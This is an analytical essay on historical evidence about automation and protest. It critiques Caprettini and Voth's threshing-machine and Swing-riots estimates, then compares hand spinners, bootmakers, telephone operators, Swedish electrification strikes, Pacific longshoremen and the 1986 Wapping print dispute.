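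Caprettini and Voth next ran a regression to estimate how the number of riots in a parish varied with the number of recorded threshing machines, holding fixed the parish's population density, share of farm workers, ratio of men to women, and distance from Elham and from the nearest newspaper town. Each additional machine was associated with 0.39 more riots, a large difference given that the average parish had 0.31.

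The result may still be misleading. Farmers who feared a riot may have decided against buying a machine, which would hide part of the machines' effect. Some unmeasured difference between parishes might also have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth calculated that unmeasured differences would need to matter 55% as much as the measured ones before the result lost statistical significance. They call this figure high, but it is rather low by the test's usual benchmark of 100%, so a good deal depends on the next step of the analysis.

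### Using soil to isolate the effect of machines

An instrumental variable is a factor that changes the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. If a researcher can find one, it works somewhat like an experiment, because it changes the suspected cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome's other possible causes.

The risk of riots may have influenced whether farmers bought threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth used heavy clay soil, which riots could not affect, as an instrument for adoption of the machines. Early threshing machines only paid for themselves on wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. Heavy clay soils in Britain hold water and are hard to work, so farmers tended to grow wheat on lighter land. A parish on heavy clay therefore had less use for a threshing machine, regardless of how discontented its labourers were.

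The method needs two estimates, both adjusted for the same kinds of parish characteristics as before. The first is how much soil changed the number of machines. Imagine 1,000 parishes entirely on heavy soil and 1,000 similar ones with none. The heavy-soil parishes would have about 34 fewer recorded machines, or 0.034 each. The second is how much soil changed the number of riots. The heavy-soil parishes would have about 218 fewer riots, or 0.218 each. If soil affected riots only through machines, the 34 missing machines must account for all 218 missing riots:

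0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per recorded machine

This is more than sixteen times the 0.39 from the simple regression.

### Why the soil estimate is so large

Caprettini and Voth give several reasons why the simple estimate is lower than the soil estimate. Fear of riots may have kept machines out of the most restless parishes, which would lower the simple estimate but not the soil estimate. Errors in the machine data could also lower the simple estimate. In their working paper of October 2019, they add that the soil estimate measures the effect only in parishes where farmers bought a machine because the land suited wheat. These were probably big wheat-growing parishes with many labourers to put out of work.

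Undercounting probably explains more of the gap than any of these. The estimate of 6.4 riots is per recorded machine, and most machines went unrecorded. Newspapers recorded machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where crowds attacked them, or 11%. If they recorded the same share of machines everywhere, there were about nine real machines for each recorded one. The 34 missing machines in the example become about 300, and the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per real machine (6.4 × 0.11). Caprettini and Voth do not make this calculation, and it is rough. The 11% is a share of parishes rather than machines, it covers only places where crowds attacked machines, and it ignores machines known from the farm surveys.

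Undercounting distorts the simple regression much less. If the machines reported in newspapers were a random sample, a parish with one recorded machine had, on average, about one more real machine than a parish with none. The figures of 0.39 and 0.7 are therefore roughly comparable, and the remaining gap is small enough that farmers' fear of riots, or other differences between wheat parishes and the rest, could explain it.

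The soil estimate seems too high for the average machine. There were 0.062 recorded machines per parish, so at 6.4 riots each they would account for 0.39 riots per parish, but the average parish had only 0.31. The paper doesn't include this calculation either. Unrecorded machines don't explain the discrepancy, because counting them would raise the number of machines and lower the effect of each by the same factor. Either each machine caused many more riots in wheat parishes than elsewhere, or soil also affected riots in some other way, or the estimate is imprecise.

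The estimate is imprecise. Neighbouring parishes have similar soil and similar riots, so they don't provide fully independent evidence. When Caprettini and Voth allowed for resemblances between parishes up to 100 kilometres apart, the margin of error roughly doubled, giving a range of about 0.4 to 12 riots per recorded machine. The link between soil and machines also looks weaker after this kind of correction. Researchers usually want an instrument to have an F-statistic, a standard measure of its strength, of at least 10. The figure for soil is 17.7 in the main analysis, but only about 4 to 10 with the corrected margins of error. The link between soil and riots remains clear after every correction. There is therefore good evidence that light-soil parishes had more riots, but much weaker evidence about how many riots each machine caused.

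### Riots in which nobody broke a machine

Crowds could break threshing machines only where there were some, so parishes with machines would have had more machine-breaking even if the machines had angered nobody. Because the main results count machine-breaking along with every other kind of incident, this could explain part of the link between machines and unrest.

The appendix addresses most of the worry that places with threshing machines had more unrest simply because they had machines to break. Only about one in six incidents was an attack on a threshing machine. Caprettini and Voth found that each recorded machine was associated with 0.10 more of these attacks and 0.29 more incidents of other kinds, such as arson. About three-quarters of the link therefore comes from incidents that could happen where there was no machine to break. The two conclude that machines acted as a catalyst for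 unrest in general.

However, they did this only for the simple regression and not for the soil estimate, where it would have been a better test. The split also can't rule out that something else about farms with machines attracted rioters. Most of the recorded machines come from advertisements for farms, and a farm with an expensive machine was probably larger and richer than its neighbours. Labourers who wanted to demand higher wages or burn a barn might have gone there even if it had no machine.

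### Could soil have caused riots by another path?

The soil estimate depends on the assumption that soil affected riots only through threshing machines. The most obvious alternative path is through wheat. Caprettini and Voth's working paper notes that grain-growing areas needed many workers at harvest but had few jobs for them the rest of the year. These areas might have had many underemployed labourers in November even without machines. But threshing wheat by hand would have provided winter work, so growing wheat may have caused less grievance where there were no machines.

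Caprettini and Voth found that heavy-soil and light-soil parishes spent similar amounts on poor relief, grew similar amounts of cereals overall and had similar shares of farm workers. These comparisons leave out wages, farm size and enclosure, any of which might differ between wheat-growing areas and other areas. Among parishes whose climate was equally good for cereals, those with heavy soil were farther from Elham, where the riots began. Soil type was therefore not distributed quite at random, though the main estimates adjust for distance from Elham.

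They also searched old newspapers for reports of arson and machine attacks between 1758 and 1829. Soil had no detectable link with unrest before 1830 but a strong link afterwards, as one would expect if the machines helped cause the unrest, since they had spread by then. But the newspapers yielded only about 0.05 incidents per parish for the whole of the 1820s, compared with about 0.17 for 1830 to 1832. With so few incidents, a moderate link in the 1820s could easily have gone unnoticed.

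The connection between soil and wheat is also weaker than the argument suggests. Going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil halved the number of recorded machines but lowered the ratio of wheat to oats sold at the nearest market by only about 7%. Each market served many parishes, which must make the difference look smaller than it was, but a bigger difference would have been more convincing.

Finally, Caprettini and Voth calculated that paths other than machines would need to account for 74% to 78% of the link between soil and riots before the effect of machines stopped being statistically significant. This supports the conclusion that machines had some effect, but the size of the effect is less certain. If half of the link ran by another path, the estimate of 6.4 would fall to 3.2.

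Threshing machines probably contributed to the riots. The simple comparison, the soil comparison and the count without machine-breaking all link the machines to more unrest, and the link holds within counties, where farming was fairly uniform. In the simple regression, it also barely changes after adjustments for enclosure and the weather in 1830. But Caprettini and Voth had too little data to adjust for discontent with the poor laws or for Irish immigration, so their results can't show that machines mattered more than either.

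### How much winter work the machines took away

The published article gives winter unemployment as 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. These figures can't be right as they stand, because the article's summary table gives average winter unemployment as 12.8%.

In Caprettini and Voth's working paper, unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and threshing machines widened that gap by 2.1 points, to 7.6. The article misreports the gap as the winter unemployment rate. The effect is real but smaller than the article's figures suggest. A rise from 5.5% to 7.6% would mean nearly two-fifths more people out of work in winter, but adding 2.1 points to a base of about 13% means roughly a sixth more.

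The unemployment figures come from fewer than 600 parishes, which answered a government questionnaire in 1833 and 1834. By then rioters had attacked hundreds of machines, so the machines' effect on unemployment may have been larger in the winter of 1830. The figures may also leave out labourers who lost their threshing work, and much of their income with it, but found a few days' work a week on the roads.

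### Where the link was stronger

To test whether workers left instead of protesting, Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, such as Manchester, Leeds and London. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half.

That fits the paper's argument about exit, but its own table contradicts the statement that there were fewer protests near manufacturing centres. Riots averaged 0.307 per parish in the nearer half of parishes and 0.308 in the farther half. Since the link between machines and riots was weaker near towns, labourers there must have rioted for reasons that had less to do with machines.

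By contrast, the link between threshing machines and riots was nearly three times as strong where landowners had enclosed more of the common land as where they had enclosed less. A family that had lost both its grazing land and its threshing work had little else to live on.

| Comparison | Extra riots per recorded machine |
| --- | --- |
| All parishes, simple regression | 0.39 |
| Attacks on threshing machines only | 0.10 |
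| All other incidents | 0.29 |
| Farther from manufacturing centres | 0.54 |
| Nearer to manufacturing centres | 0.17 |
| More land enclosed | 0.62 |
| Less land enclosed | 0.22 |
| All parishes, using soil | 6.4 |
| Using soil, within counties | 4.4 |

Caprettini and Voth call the results on towns and enclosure "suggestive" because they come from simple regressions. They could not use soil to predict machines here because the relationship is too weak once the sample is cut in half, with F-statistics as low as 2.3. Parishes near Leeds also differed from parishes in Wiltshire in many ways besides the chance of a factory job. For instance, farm wages may have been higher near Leeds because farmers had to compete with mills for workers. The enclosure data cover whole districts rather than single parishes and exist for only about two-thirds of the sample.

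### How the riots spread

Many parishes rioted because a neighbouring parish had. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021) tracks 2,818 riots across 10,335 English parishes over 40 weeks. It is usually hard to tell whether riots spread between neighbouring places or whether those places simply have the same problems. But the 1830 riots took weeks to cross the country, and soil, poverty and land ownership hardly changed in that time. Aidt and colleagues could therefore compare each parish with itself in different weeks to test whether it was more likely to riot just after its neighbours had.

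One riot within ten kilometres raised the number of riots in a parish by more than half. A riot in a well-connected parish could set off more than one further riot the next week, enough to make a wave grow explosively. News of the riots seems to have travelled by word of mouth between neighbours and at fairs. Being near a coach stop or a newspaper made no detectable difference. Arrests reduced later rioting in the parish where they happened, but not in the parishes around it.

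In an earlier, 2017 version of the study, Aidt and colleagues estimated that contagion multiplied the effect of social and economic conditions by 2.65. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, put the multiplier at more than three. They also found that poor economic conditions both set off riots and made a parish more likely to catch them from its neighbours, while the presence of potential leaders only made riots more likely to spread to a parish.

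If riots spread from villages with threshing machines to villages without them, comparing the two kinds of parish understates the total unrest the machines caused, because the riots that spread count as riots without a machine. This contagion may also help explain why the soil estimate is so high. Light-soil parishes often lay next to other light-soil parishes that had machines, and the method attributes any riots that spread from those neighbours to a parish's own machines.

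Riots in one parish helped set off riots in others, so the 3,000 incidents cannot be treated as 3,000 separate decisions by labourers who had weighed up their grievances. Machines could have modestly raised the chance of rioting in a few hundred parishes, and the unrest could then have spread across the country. In a year when the first riots died out, the same effect might have led to almost no further incidents.

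### Reform and later machinery

The riots also changed national politics. The Duke of Wellington's government, which opposed electoral reform, fell in November 1830, at the height of the riots. A general election followed in 1831, and in 1832 Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which redistributed seats and let more men vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They found that voters who had seen the violence firsthand were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. One explanation is that the propertied minority who could vote preferred reform to the risk of revolution.

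Unrest seems to have swayed members of Parliament less than voters. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied a House of Commons vote on the reform bill on 22 March 1831, before the election. They found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important part in how members voted. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but they detected none from unrest in the countryside. This is compatible with the finding on voters if the riots helped reform mainly by changing who sat in the next Parliament. The labourers themselves gained little from reform, since the Act did not give them the vote.

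The riots may also have slowed the spread of machines, as Hobsbawm believed. In their October 2019 working paper, Caprettini and Voth counted threshing and mowing machines, both of which saved labour, in newspaper advertisements from eight years between 1832 and 1853. They looked only at parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine. Among these, a parish at an average distance from the riots adopted 42% more of the machines than one that had riots. In a separate comparison, a parish at the average distance of 32 kilometres had a third more inventors with patents than a parish that had riots. They say the slowdown lasted for decades, although their patent records stop in 1843.

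Neither result appears in the article that Caprettini and Voth published the following year. The machine count may miss some threshers, because a farmer whose neighbour's machine rioters had destroyed might well have bought one and kept it out of the newspapers.

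## Which large job losses passed with little revolt?

The labourers who broke threshing machines in 1830 were trying to protect their winter work. Women in many of the same counties had for decades been losing work spinning yarn at home on a wheel, with much less disorder. They spun whenever a local merchant supplied the wool, flax or cotton, and they spun most in winter, when farms had little for them to do.

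Britain had about 700,000 hand spinners around 1770, or 8% of the population, according to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 article in *Past & Present*. Spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside farming. Machines raised each spinner's output more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. At the 1851 census, less than 1% of the population worked in the factory jobs that the machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Britain had about 21 million people by then, so there were at most about 210,000 of these jobs, and women and girls held fewer than 105,000 of them.

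### What the parishes reported

Nobody measured unemployment in those years, so Schneider used more than 200 descriptive sources. The most useful are the tours of England that the farming writer Arthur Young published around 1770, Frederick Eden's survey of the poor in 1797, and the replies that parishes sent to the Poor Law Commission of 1834. Young reported that women had work in most places he described, and that they spun in more than half. Eden still found only a handful of places where women's work was scarce or seasonal. But of the 1,563 parishes that replied to the commission, 34% said that women had little or only irregular work, and 14% said they had none.

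The best comparison comes from places that appear in both Young's tours and the parish replies. Around 1770, only one of these places had little or irregular work for women, and more than 40% had spinning. By the 1830s, none reported spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women.

The sources can't show how many women lost their livelihood. Many spinners worked part-time, so the loss usually meant fewer days of work rather than no work. A parish where farms had stopped hiring women would also have sent the commission much the same answer as one that had lost its spinning, and *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) notes that the two losses coincided. Several parishes did blame the end of spinning unprompted, which supports Schneider's argument.

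Factory spinning paid about twice as much in the 1790s as hand spinning had averaged over the century, but few hand spinners could take factory jobs. The early mills needed fast rivers, so they stood in places like the Peak District, and many owners staffed them with orphans from the workhouse. A farm labourer's wife in Norfolk could hardly move there. Humphries and Schneider found that many families fell back on parish relief. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780, but the government did nothing.

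Crowds in Lancashire and Somerset destroyed spinning jennies and mills between 1768 and 1781, but the main attacks ended just as the job losses in hand spinning were beginning. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), Schneider's earlier working paper, dates the effect on households from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s. Hand spinners were many times more numerous than the croppers of Yorkshire, but for most of that time they resisted far less.

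The change to machine spinning was gradual in many places. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, reports that by 1791 spinning jennies at Barnstaple and Ottery St Mary in Devon had made spinners uneasy but had not noticeably affected the trade. At Pucklechurch, near Bristol, machines were pushing out the less skilled spinners, and the rest had to produce finer thread for the same money.

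The loss of spinning may still have contributed to later riots. East Anglia and the West Country were centres of hand spinning, and both had serious rural unrest between 1816 and 1830. A family that could no longer earn money from spinning would have depended more on the husband's threshing. This link is hard to test because few records show how much each parish spun before the machines came.

### Bootmakers

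Total employment in English bootmaking changed little as sewing machines and later inventions turned the craft into a factory industry. *What Victorian Bootmakers Can Teach*, a 2026 Platypus Economics account of research by the economic historian Hillary Vipond, gives about 220,000 workers in 1851 and 213,000 in 1911. But when Vipond sorted bootmakers in the census by task for her 2024 doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, she found that 152,000 craft jobs had disappeared and 144,000 new jobs had appeared, both slightly more than in her earlier estimate.

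In her thesis, Vipond followed individuals from one census to the next and found that working bootmakers, especially men, rarely lost their jobs. They went on meeting some continued demand for handmade boots, while young men increasingly chose not to enter the trade. Schneider and Vipond's earlier statement that bootmakers did not move from the old jobs into the new ones therefore does not mean that 150,000 people were thrown out of work.

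Women probably did worse. Binders, most of them women, sewed the upper part of the boot by hand, and the sewing machine took over this task within a few years of its arrival. In an early report on the project, Vipond (2020) estimated that about 30,000 women bootmakers became unemployed and that nearly every county lost 90% of its binders. Most of the new machine-sewing jobs also went to women, but those jobs were concentrated in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. The thesis's reassuring result is probably more reliable for men, because women usually changed their surname when they married, which makes them hard to follow between censuses.

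Bootmakers did protest. Organised workers kept the sewing machine out of England in 1855. In November 1857 a workers' society in Northampton called a strike against it and urged members to find work in other towns. According to Northampton Museums' *Northampton shoemaking*, the strike was short because the manufacturers sent the work to Leicester. But the resistance evidently outlasted that strike. The Spectator reported in February 1859 that boot workers had been combining against the machine since October 1857 and had just won the support of Stafford, another shoemaking town. Platypus Economics also mentions a district where thousands struck for more than a year.

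A larger dispute came in 1895. *Boot-makers' Strikes*, a news cable of 8 March printed in the Feilding Star, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that 10,000 workers in Leicestershire had struck to limit what the machines produced. Fox, in *The Great Lockout 1895*, part of a history of the boot workers' union, instead describes strikes at nine firms, mainly over pay and working arrangements. Employers responded by locking out union members in all the main bootmaking centres for nearly six weeks. Machinery was part of the dispute on either account, since the employers had demanded the right to introduce it without notice and an end to union limits on output. Fox reports some stone-throwing but little or no violence. In Rushden, Northamptonshire, the locked-out workers met in a chapel every morning and marched in the afternoon.

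Mass strikes count as social unrest, so bootmaking doesn't belong among the quiet cases, although someone who counted only riots would put it there.

### Telephone operators

American telephone operators are a better example of jobs lost with little revolt. Operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard, and in the 1920s this was among the most common jobs for young women. Dial telephones let people connect local calls themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) covers nearly 3,000 cities, 332 of which had begun to switch to dial by 1940. Smaller cities usually switched their whole service at once, and the number of operators aged 16 to 25 then fell by 50 to 80%.

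Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, rechecked this decline and found that operator jobs had been growing unusually fast in the cities that were about to automate. The final version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), adjusted for each city's population in the same census year, which hid much of that growth. With population measured in 1910 instead, the result would survive a difference in trends up to 0.7 times the largest one before automation, rather than 2.15 times. Arora still concludes that automation reduced the number of operators, but with a smaller margin for error than the published study suggested.

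Young women who reached working age after their city switched to dial were as likely to have a job as those before them. They became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers instead of operators. Existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared cities with and without dial. Operators in cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. A government survey followed 78 displaced operators for a year. By then the telephone company had rehired 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere. The other 27, about a third, had neither been rehired nor found other work, though some may not have wanted a job.

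Operators knew how to strike. In April 1919 they shut down the telephone system across New England and won higher pay and a guarantee of their right to organise. According to Mass Moments, a history website, the strike convinced the company to depend less on operators, and dial telephones followed within a few years. If so, unrest helped cause automation.

That is probably only a small part of the explanation. AT&T, the parent company, began recommending automatic switching for large cities in 1917. Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T did so mainly because connecting calls by hand became much more complicated as networks grew. Cities with unionised operators were more likely to automate, but population mattered far more. In Massachusetts, Lawrence switched to dial in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939, which suggests the company was in no hurry to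 get rid of its operators.

New England's operators struck again in 1923 and lost. Simons (1923) wrote in *'Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine*, an article in the left-wing newspaper The Worker, that the company was already installing automatic telephones and wanted to eliminate union opposition. Simons was plainly on the strikers' side, but the timing of the strike is consistent with this claim. Unions did little about automation afterwards. Solidarities' *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators*, a blog review of books on the subject, says that skilled workers tended to dominate the later telephone union and that it never challenged how management used technology. None of these accounts describes a strike against the dial telephone, though a brief walkout in one small town would be easy to miss.

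### Farm workers in the twentieth century

American farming lost far more workers than any of these trades, but there was no equivalent of the Swing riots. About two in five workers were in agriculture in 1900, and about one in fifty in 2000. Tractors, combine harvesters and mechanical cotton pickers took over most of the work, and many farm families moved to towns, often for better pay.

But there was some unrest. In the 1930s, landowners in the cotton South evicted many tenant families, partly because the federal government was paying them to grow less cotton and partly because tractors had reduced the need for tenants. Tenants in Arkansas founded the Southern Tenant Farmers' Union in 1934, and cotton pickers struck for higher pay the following year. Machinery at most contributed to the unrest. Midwestern farmers blockaded roads in 1932 to protest low prices, and many of them owned tractors.

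It's also hard to say how much of the decline machines caused. Some planters bought mechanical cotton pickers after their workers had left for better jobs in the cities, so those workers had little reason to riot over the machines.

### Engels' pause

Wages can also lag behind output for a generation without bringing down a government. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Wages grew faster than output for the rest of the century. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) uses cotton workers to illustrate how slowly the gains reached ordinary people. In a few decades, power looms displaced several hundred thousand hand weavers who had once earned a good living.

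The wage figures may even make the period look better than it was. They measure the pay of people in work, so they leave out the income families lost when spinning work disappeared. A labourer whose wage had risen by a tenth could easily have had a lower household income than his father.

Britain had no revolution during Engels' pause, but nearly all the English machine-breaking described earlier took place then, and the period ended with an armed rising at Newport in 1839 by Chartists, who wanted votes for working men. Wages lagged for sixty years, while the riots came in short bursts and most places had none, so stagnant wages are a poor guide to when and where unrest will happen.

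### Why people stayed quiet

Researchers have offered several explanations for why some large job losses led to little revolt. The table compares how well each explanation fits the three trades with the best evidence.

| Possible explanation | Hand spinners | Bootmakers | Telephone operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit to other work | Few had any | Good for young men | Good for newcomers, worse for operators |
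| Slow adoption, with fewer new hires | Gradual in many places | Yes | Slow nationally, sudden in each town |
| Scattered or poorly organised workers | Yes | Binders only | In some cities |
| Women's exclusion from formal bargaining | Yes | Binders only | Partly |
| Compensation | Parish relief | No clear sign of any | Some help finding jobs |
| Fear of repression | Possible | Did not prevent strikes | Possible after 1923 |
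| Protest against the machines | Mostly before 1782 | Large strikes | None known |

Leaving for other work can't explain why the spinners stayed quiet, because most of them had nowhere to go. This explanation fits the young American women who became typists, and it may fit Swedish ironworkers in the nineteenth century. *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution* (Bengtsson and Poignant, 2023) found that displaced ironworkers moved around the country more than others and ended up in occupations that paid about 10% less. The study covers careers rather than strikes, so it doesn't show whether the ironworkers stayed quiet. The Swing riots offer only mixed support for the explanation, since labourers near manufacturing towns rioted as often as those farther away.

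Slow adoption seems to do more to prevent dismissals than to prevent protest. The Northampton bootmakers struck in 1857, when the sewing machine had barely arrived and few of them could have lost work to it. Telephone operators faced a sudden change in each town but did not strike over it.

High turnover may be part of the reason. According to AT&T's records, up to 40% of operators left each year, and a town needed two or three years to prepare for dial. At that rate, 36 of every 100 operators would still be there after two years, and about 22 after three. A company that filled the gaps with temporary staff could have cut most of its permanent jobs without dismissing many people. This is a rough calculation based on the highest reported rate, and women who had made a career of the job, who had the most to lose, would have left much less often.

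Vipond concludes that the speed of adoption determines who bears the loss. When adoption is slow, older workers keep their jobs and young people have to look for other work. A young man who never became a bootmaker had no employer to strike against and no union to organize a strike. Slow adoption therefore probably reduces protest in the later stages, though it did not prevent the strikes of the 1850s.

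The spinners were also scattered, each working alone at home, but their distance from the machines may have mattered more. Spinners in Norfolk were losing their work to mills on the other side of the country and had nothing nearby to attack. The English crowds that did break spinning machines lived close to them, as did the home spinners who wrecked the mills at Uşak. Lancashire's handloom weavers also worked at home, yet they joined together to smash power looms in 1826. This evidence comes from only a few towns, but it fits the distance explanation better than the idea that home workers can't organise.

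Women's exclusion from unions and politics probably made their losses easier for employers and governments to ignore. That can't fully explain the lack of revolt, because women led the attack at Uşak and women telephone operators won the strike of 1919. For the hand spinners, nobody can separate the effect of being women from the effect of having only part-time work. Their wages supplemented other family income, and families absorbed much of the loss. Resistance to the scribbling engine somewhat supports the part-time explanation, since the workers who fought it hardest did nothing but scribbling. Threshing is a counterexample, because it was only seasonal work and labourers still rioted when they lost it.

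Parish relief may have kept some spinners' families from desperation. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that relief partly hid the distress from later historians. Relief did not prevent the Swing riots, but it was highest where work was scarcest, so a simple comparison of parishes can't show whether it calmed people.

Fear of repression is the hardest explanation to test. The spinners lived under the same harsh laws as the Luddites and the Swing rioters, who rioted anyway, so fear can explain the difference only if it discouraged women more than men or if the spinners thought they had less chance of winning. The best evidence would be letters or testimony from people who considered breaking a machine and decided against it, but poor women who spun at home left few records. The operators' defeat in 1923 is easier to interpret because most towns had not yet switched to dial, and operators elsewhere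 could see what had happened to the women in New England.

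## What form has protest against automation taken since 1900?

In Sweden, organised strikes replaced riots in the second half of the nineteenth century. Riots had mostly happened in hard times, but strikes were more common in good times, when workers were hard to replace. If protest changed in the same way elsewhere, looking only for machine-breaking will miss much of the unrest over technology since 1900.

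### Strikes and electricity in Sweden

*More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) studies whether the arrival of electricity led to strikes. The share of Swedish parishes connected to a power grid rose from less than 5% in 1906 to more than 40% by 1916. Electricity threatened some of the same work as the threshing machines of 1830. A small electric motor could thresh, clean and crush grain, and it cost less than an unskilled labourer earned in a year.

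Places with growing industries might have both got electricity early and been prone to strikes, so simply comparing places with and without electricity could mislead. Molinder and colleagues therefore focused on the Western Line, a power line that the Swedish state planned between two large hydroelectric plants. The state chose the plants' sites largely for their waterfalls, and the parishes in between got early access to electricity because of where they happened to be. In 1900 these 192 parishes had been much like the rest of the country. The researchers compared the change in strikes there after connection with the change in other parishes, using 2,470 parishes in all.

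In one study, connecting parishes to the electricity grid raised the number of strikes by about 11% and the number of strikers by about 42%. Strikes had not been rising unusually fast in these parishes beforehand. The result also held without the parishes nearest the power plants, where construction work might have affected the local economy.

The 11% figure is the increase in the number of strikes plus one, a measure the researchers used because most parishes had no strikes at all. The average parish had about 0.3 strikes in a period of a few years, and 11% of 1.3 is about 0.14 extra strikes, or nearly half as many again. In a simpler version of the test, connection raised the chance that a parish had any strike by about 8 percentage points.

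Few of the strikers objected to electricity. Molinder and colleagues separated "offensive" strikes, for higher wages, from "defensive" ones, against wage cuts or layoffs. By their measure, offensive strikes rose by almost 10% and defensive strikes by 3%. They found only two strikes in their whole dataset that workers might have called to block new technology. They conclude that electricity gave workers more bargaining power, and that workers used it to demand a share of the gains.

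Other evidence supports this. The workforce in connected parishes grew by about 11%. The extra strikes came from outside farming, mainly in parishes that were already industrial, where employers would have had trouble replacing workers. Farm labourers had the most to lose from electric motors, but they did not strike significantly more. They had no lasting national union until 1918, whereas about half of Sweden's metalworkers were unionised by 1900.

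The contrast between offensive and defensive strikes is weaker than it looks. Defensive strikes were much rarer, so a small increase in their number could be just as large in proportion. Outside farming, the margins of error for the two kinds of strike overlap. Strikers' demands also don't always reveal their grievances, because a craftsman who expected a machine to replace him in a few years might well have asked for more money in the meantime.

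Even so, technology seems to have increased unrest in Sweden while creating jobs. Someone who used job losses to predict unrest would have expected it among farm labourers and missed it in the factories.

### A negotiated change on the Pacific coast

Longshoremen, who load and unload ships, worked in American Pacific ports under rules that limited the size of each load, fixed the number of men in a gang and sometimes made employers pay for handling the same cargo twice. In 1960 their union gave up many of these rules in exchange for money.

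The *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), signed by the longshoremen's union and the Pacific Maritime Association, allowed shipping employers to change working methods and use labour-saving devices. In return, the employers promised to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed longshoremen a minimum number of paid hours a week if machines reduced their work, but not if trade declined. If the union broke the agreement with a stoppage, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

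FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history page, estimates that employers saved about $200 million over the period of the contract, roughly seven times what they put into the fund. The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, so casual workers and young men who would once have become longshoremen got nothing from it. As in bootmaking, much of the loss fell on people who never entered the trade.

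The Pacific coast had already gone twelve years without a coastwide strike when the two sides signed the agreement that is credited with keeping the peace, and it went another eleven years without one. Then shipping containers, which factories and warehouses could pack far from the docks, began to take away much of the remaining work.

On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen went on strike. They closed the ports for 134 days in all, with a break when President Nixon obtained a court order. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) calls the strike the longest longshore strike in the country's history and puts mechanisation at the centre of the dispute. The longshoremen wanted a guaranteed week's pay and the work of packing and unpacking containers; they were not trying to get rid of containers.

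They got part of this in February 1972. The employers guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week and a second class of workers 18 hours, with the total capped at $5.2 million a year. They also agreed to a tax on containers that other workers packed near the ports, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal that May. The next contract, in 1973, allowed the registered workforce to shrink only as men left or retired.

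Over the following decades, containers eliminated thousands of union jobs, while the remaining longshoremen became very well paid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, reports in *Contract Highlights* that full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024. Kagan found that American longshoremen had captured more of the gains from mechanisation than Dutch ones had.

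The 1960 agreement probably reduced conflict for a time. On the East and Gulf coasts, by contrast, every contract renewal for ten years brought a strike and a court injunction, according to Stowe in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*. The Pacific ports look peaceful if the record ends in 1966, but not if it runs to 1972. A 134-day shutdown of a whole coast's ports is a mass strike on any definition, so the Pacific ports can't be listed as a case of technological change without unrest.

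### Wapping

Newspaper printing in London changed much more abruptly. Journalists had handed their articles to compositors, who set them in type. Computers let journalists enter the text themselves, which eliminated most of the compositors' work. According to *The Wapping Dispute*, a page from the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, 670 printers at a new plant in Wapping, east London, did work that had taken 6,800 people on Fleet Street, the newspapers' traditional home.

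The plant belonged to News International, Rupert Murdoch's company, which published The Times and The Sun. Blissett's *Fatally Divided* reconstructs what happened from interviews with union officials and managers. Through 1985 the print unions believed they were negotiating their members' move to Wapping, while the company was secretly arranging with the electricians' union for other people to run the presses. The company then demanded an end to strikes and to the unions' control of hiring, and insisted that managers alone decide when to introduce new technology.

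Members of the two main print unions voted to strike, by 3,534 to 52 in one and 843 to 117 in the other. The strike began on 24 January 1986. The next day the company dismissed all 5,500 strikers, on legal advice that it would then owe them no redundancy pay.

Union veterans reject the idea that they were fighting the technology. *Going to the Press* (History & Policy, 2011) records a seminar held that year, at which several said that they had been negotiating over computers for some time. A former member of the strike committee said that his branch had wanted to leave Fleet Street's old and unsafe buildings. These veterans were on the losing side and were speaking 25 years later, and the unions' earlier record is less accommodating. Printers at The Times stopped work for a year in 1978 and 1979 over staff cuts and over journalists typing their own copy. The London branches also blocked a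 national union plan to offer more flexible working in return for job security. The unions seem to have been willing to accept the machines if they kept control over staffing, much as Nuvolari describes the machine-breakers of the industrial revolution.

The strikers had few ways to put pressure on the company, since it no longer needed them to print its papers. It moved the papers by road, so sympathetic railway workers couldn't help. Some union members at newspaper wholesalers refused to handle the papers, but the High Court ruled this unlawful and seized the larger union's assets when that union refused to comply. The strikers were left with mass picketing at the gates. On 3 May 1986 mounted police charged a crowd of more than 12,000, and over 250 demonstrators were hurt.

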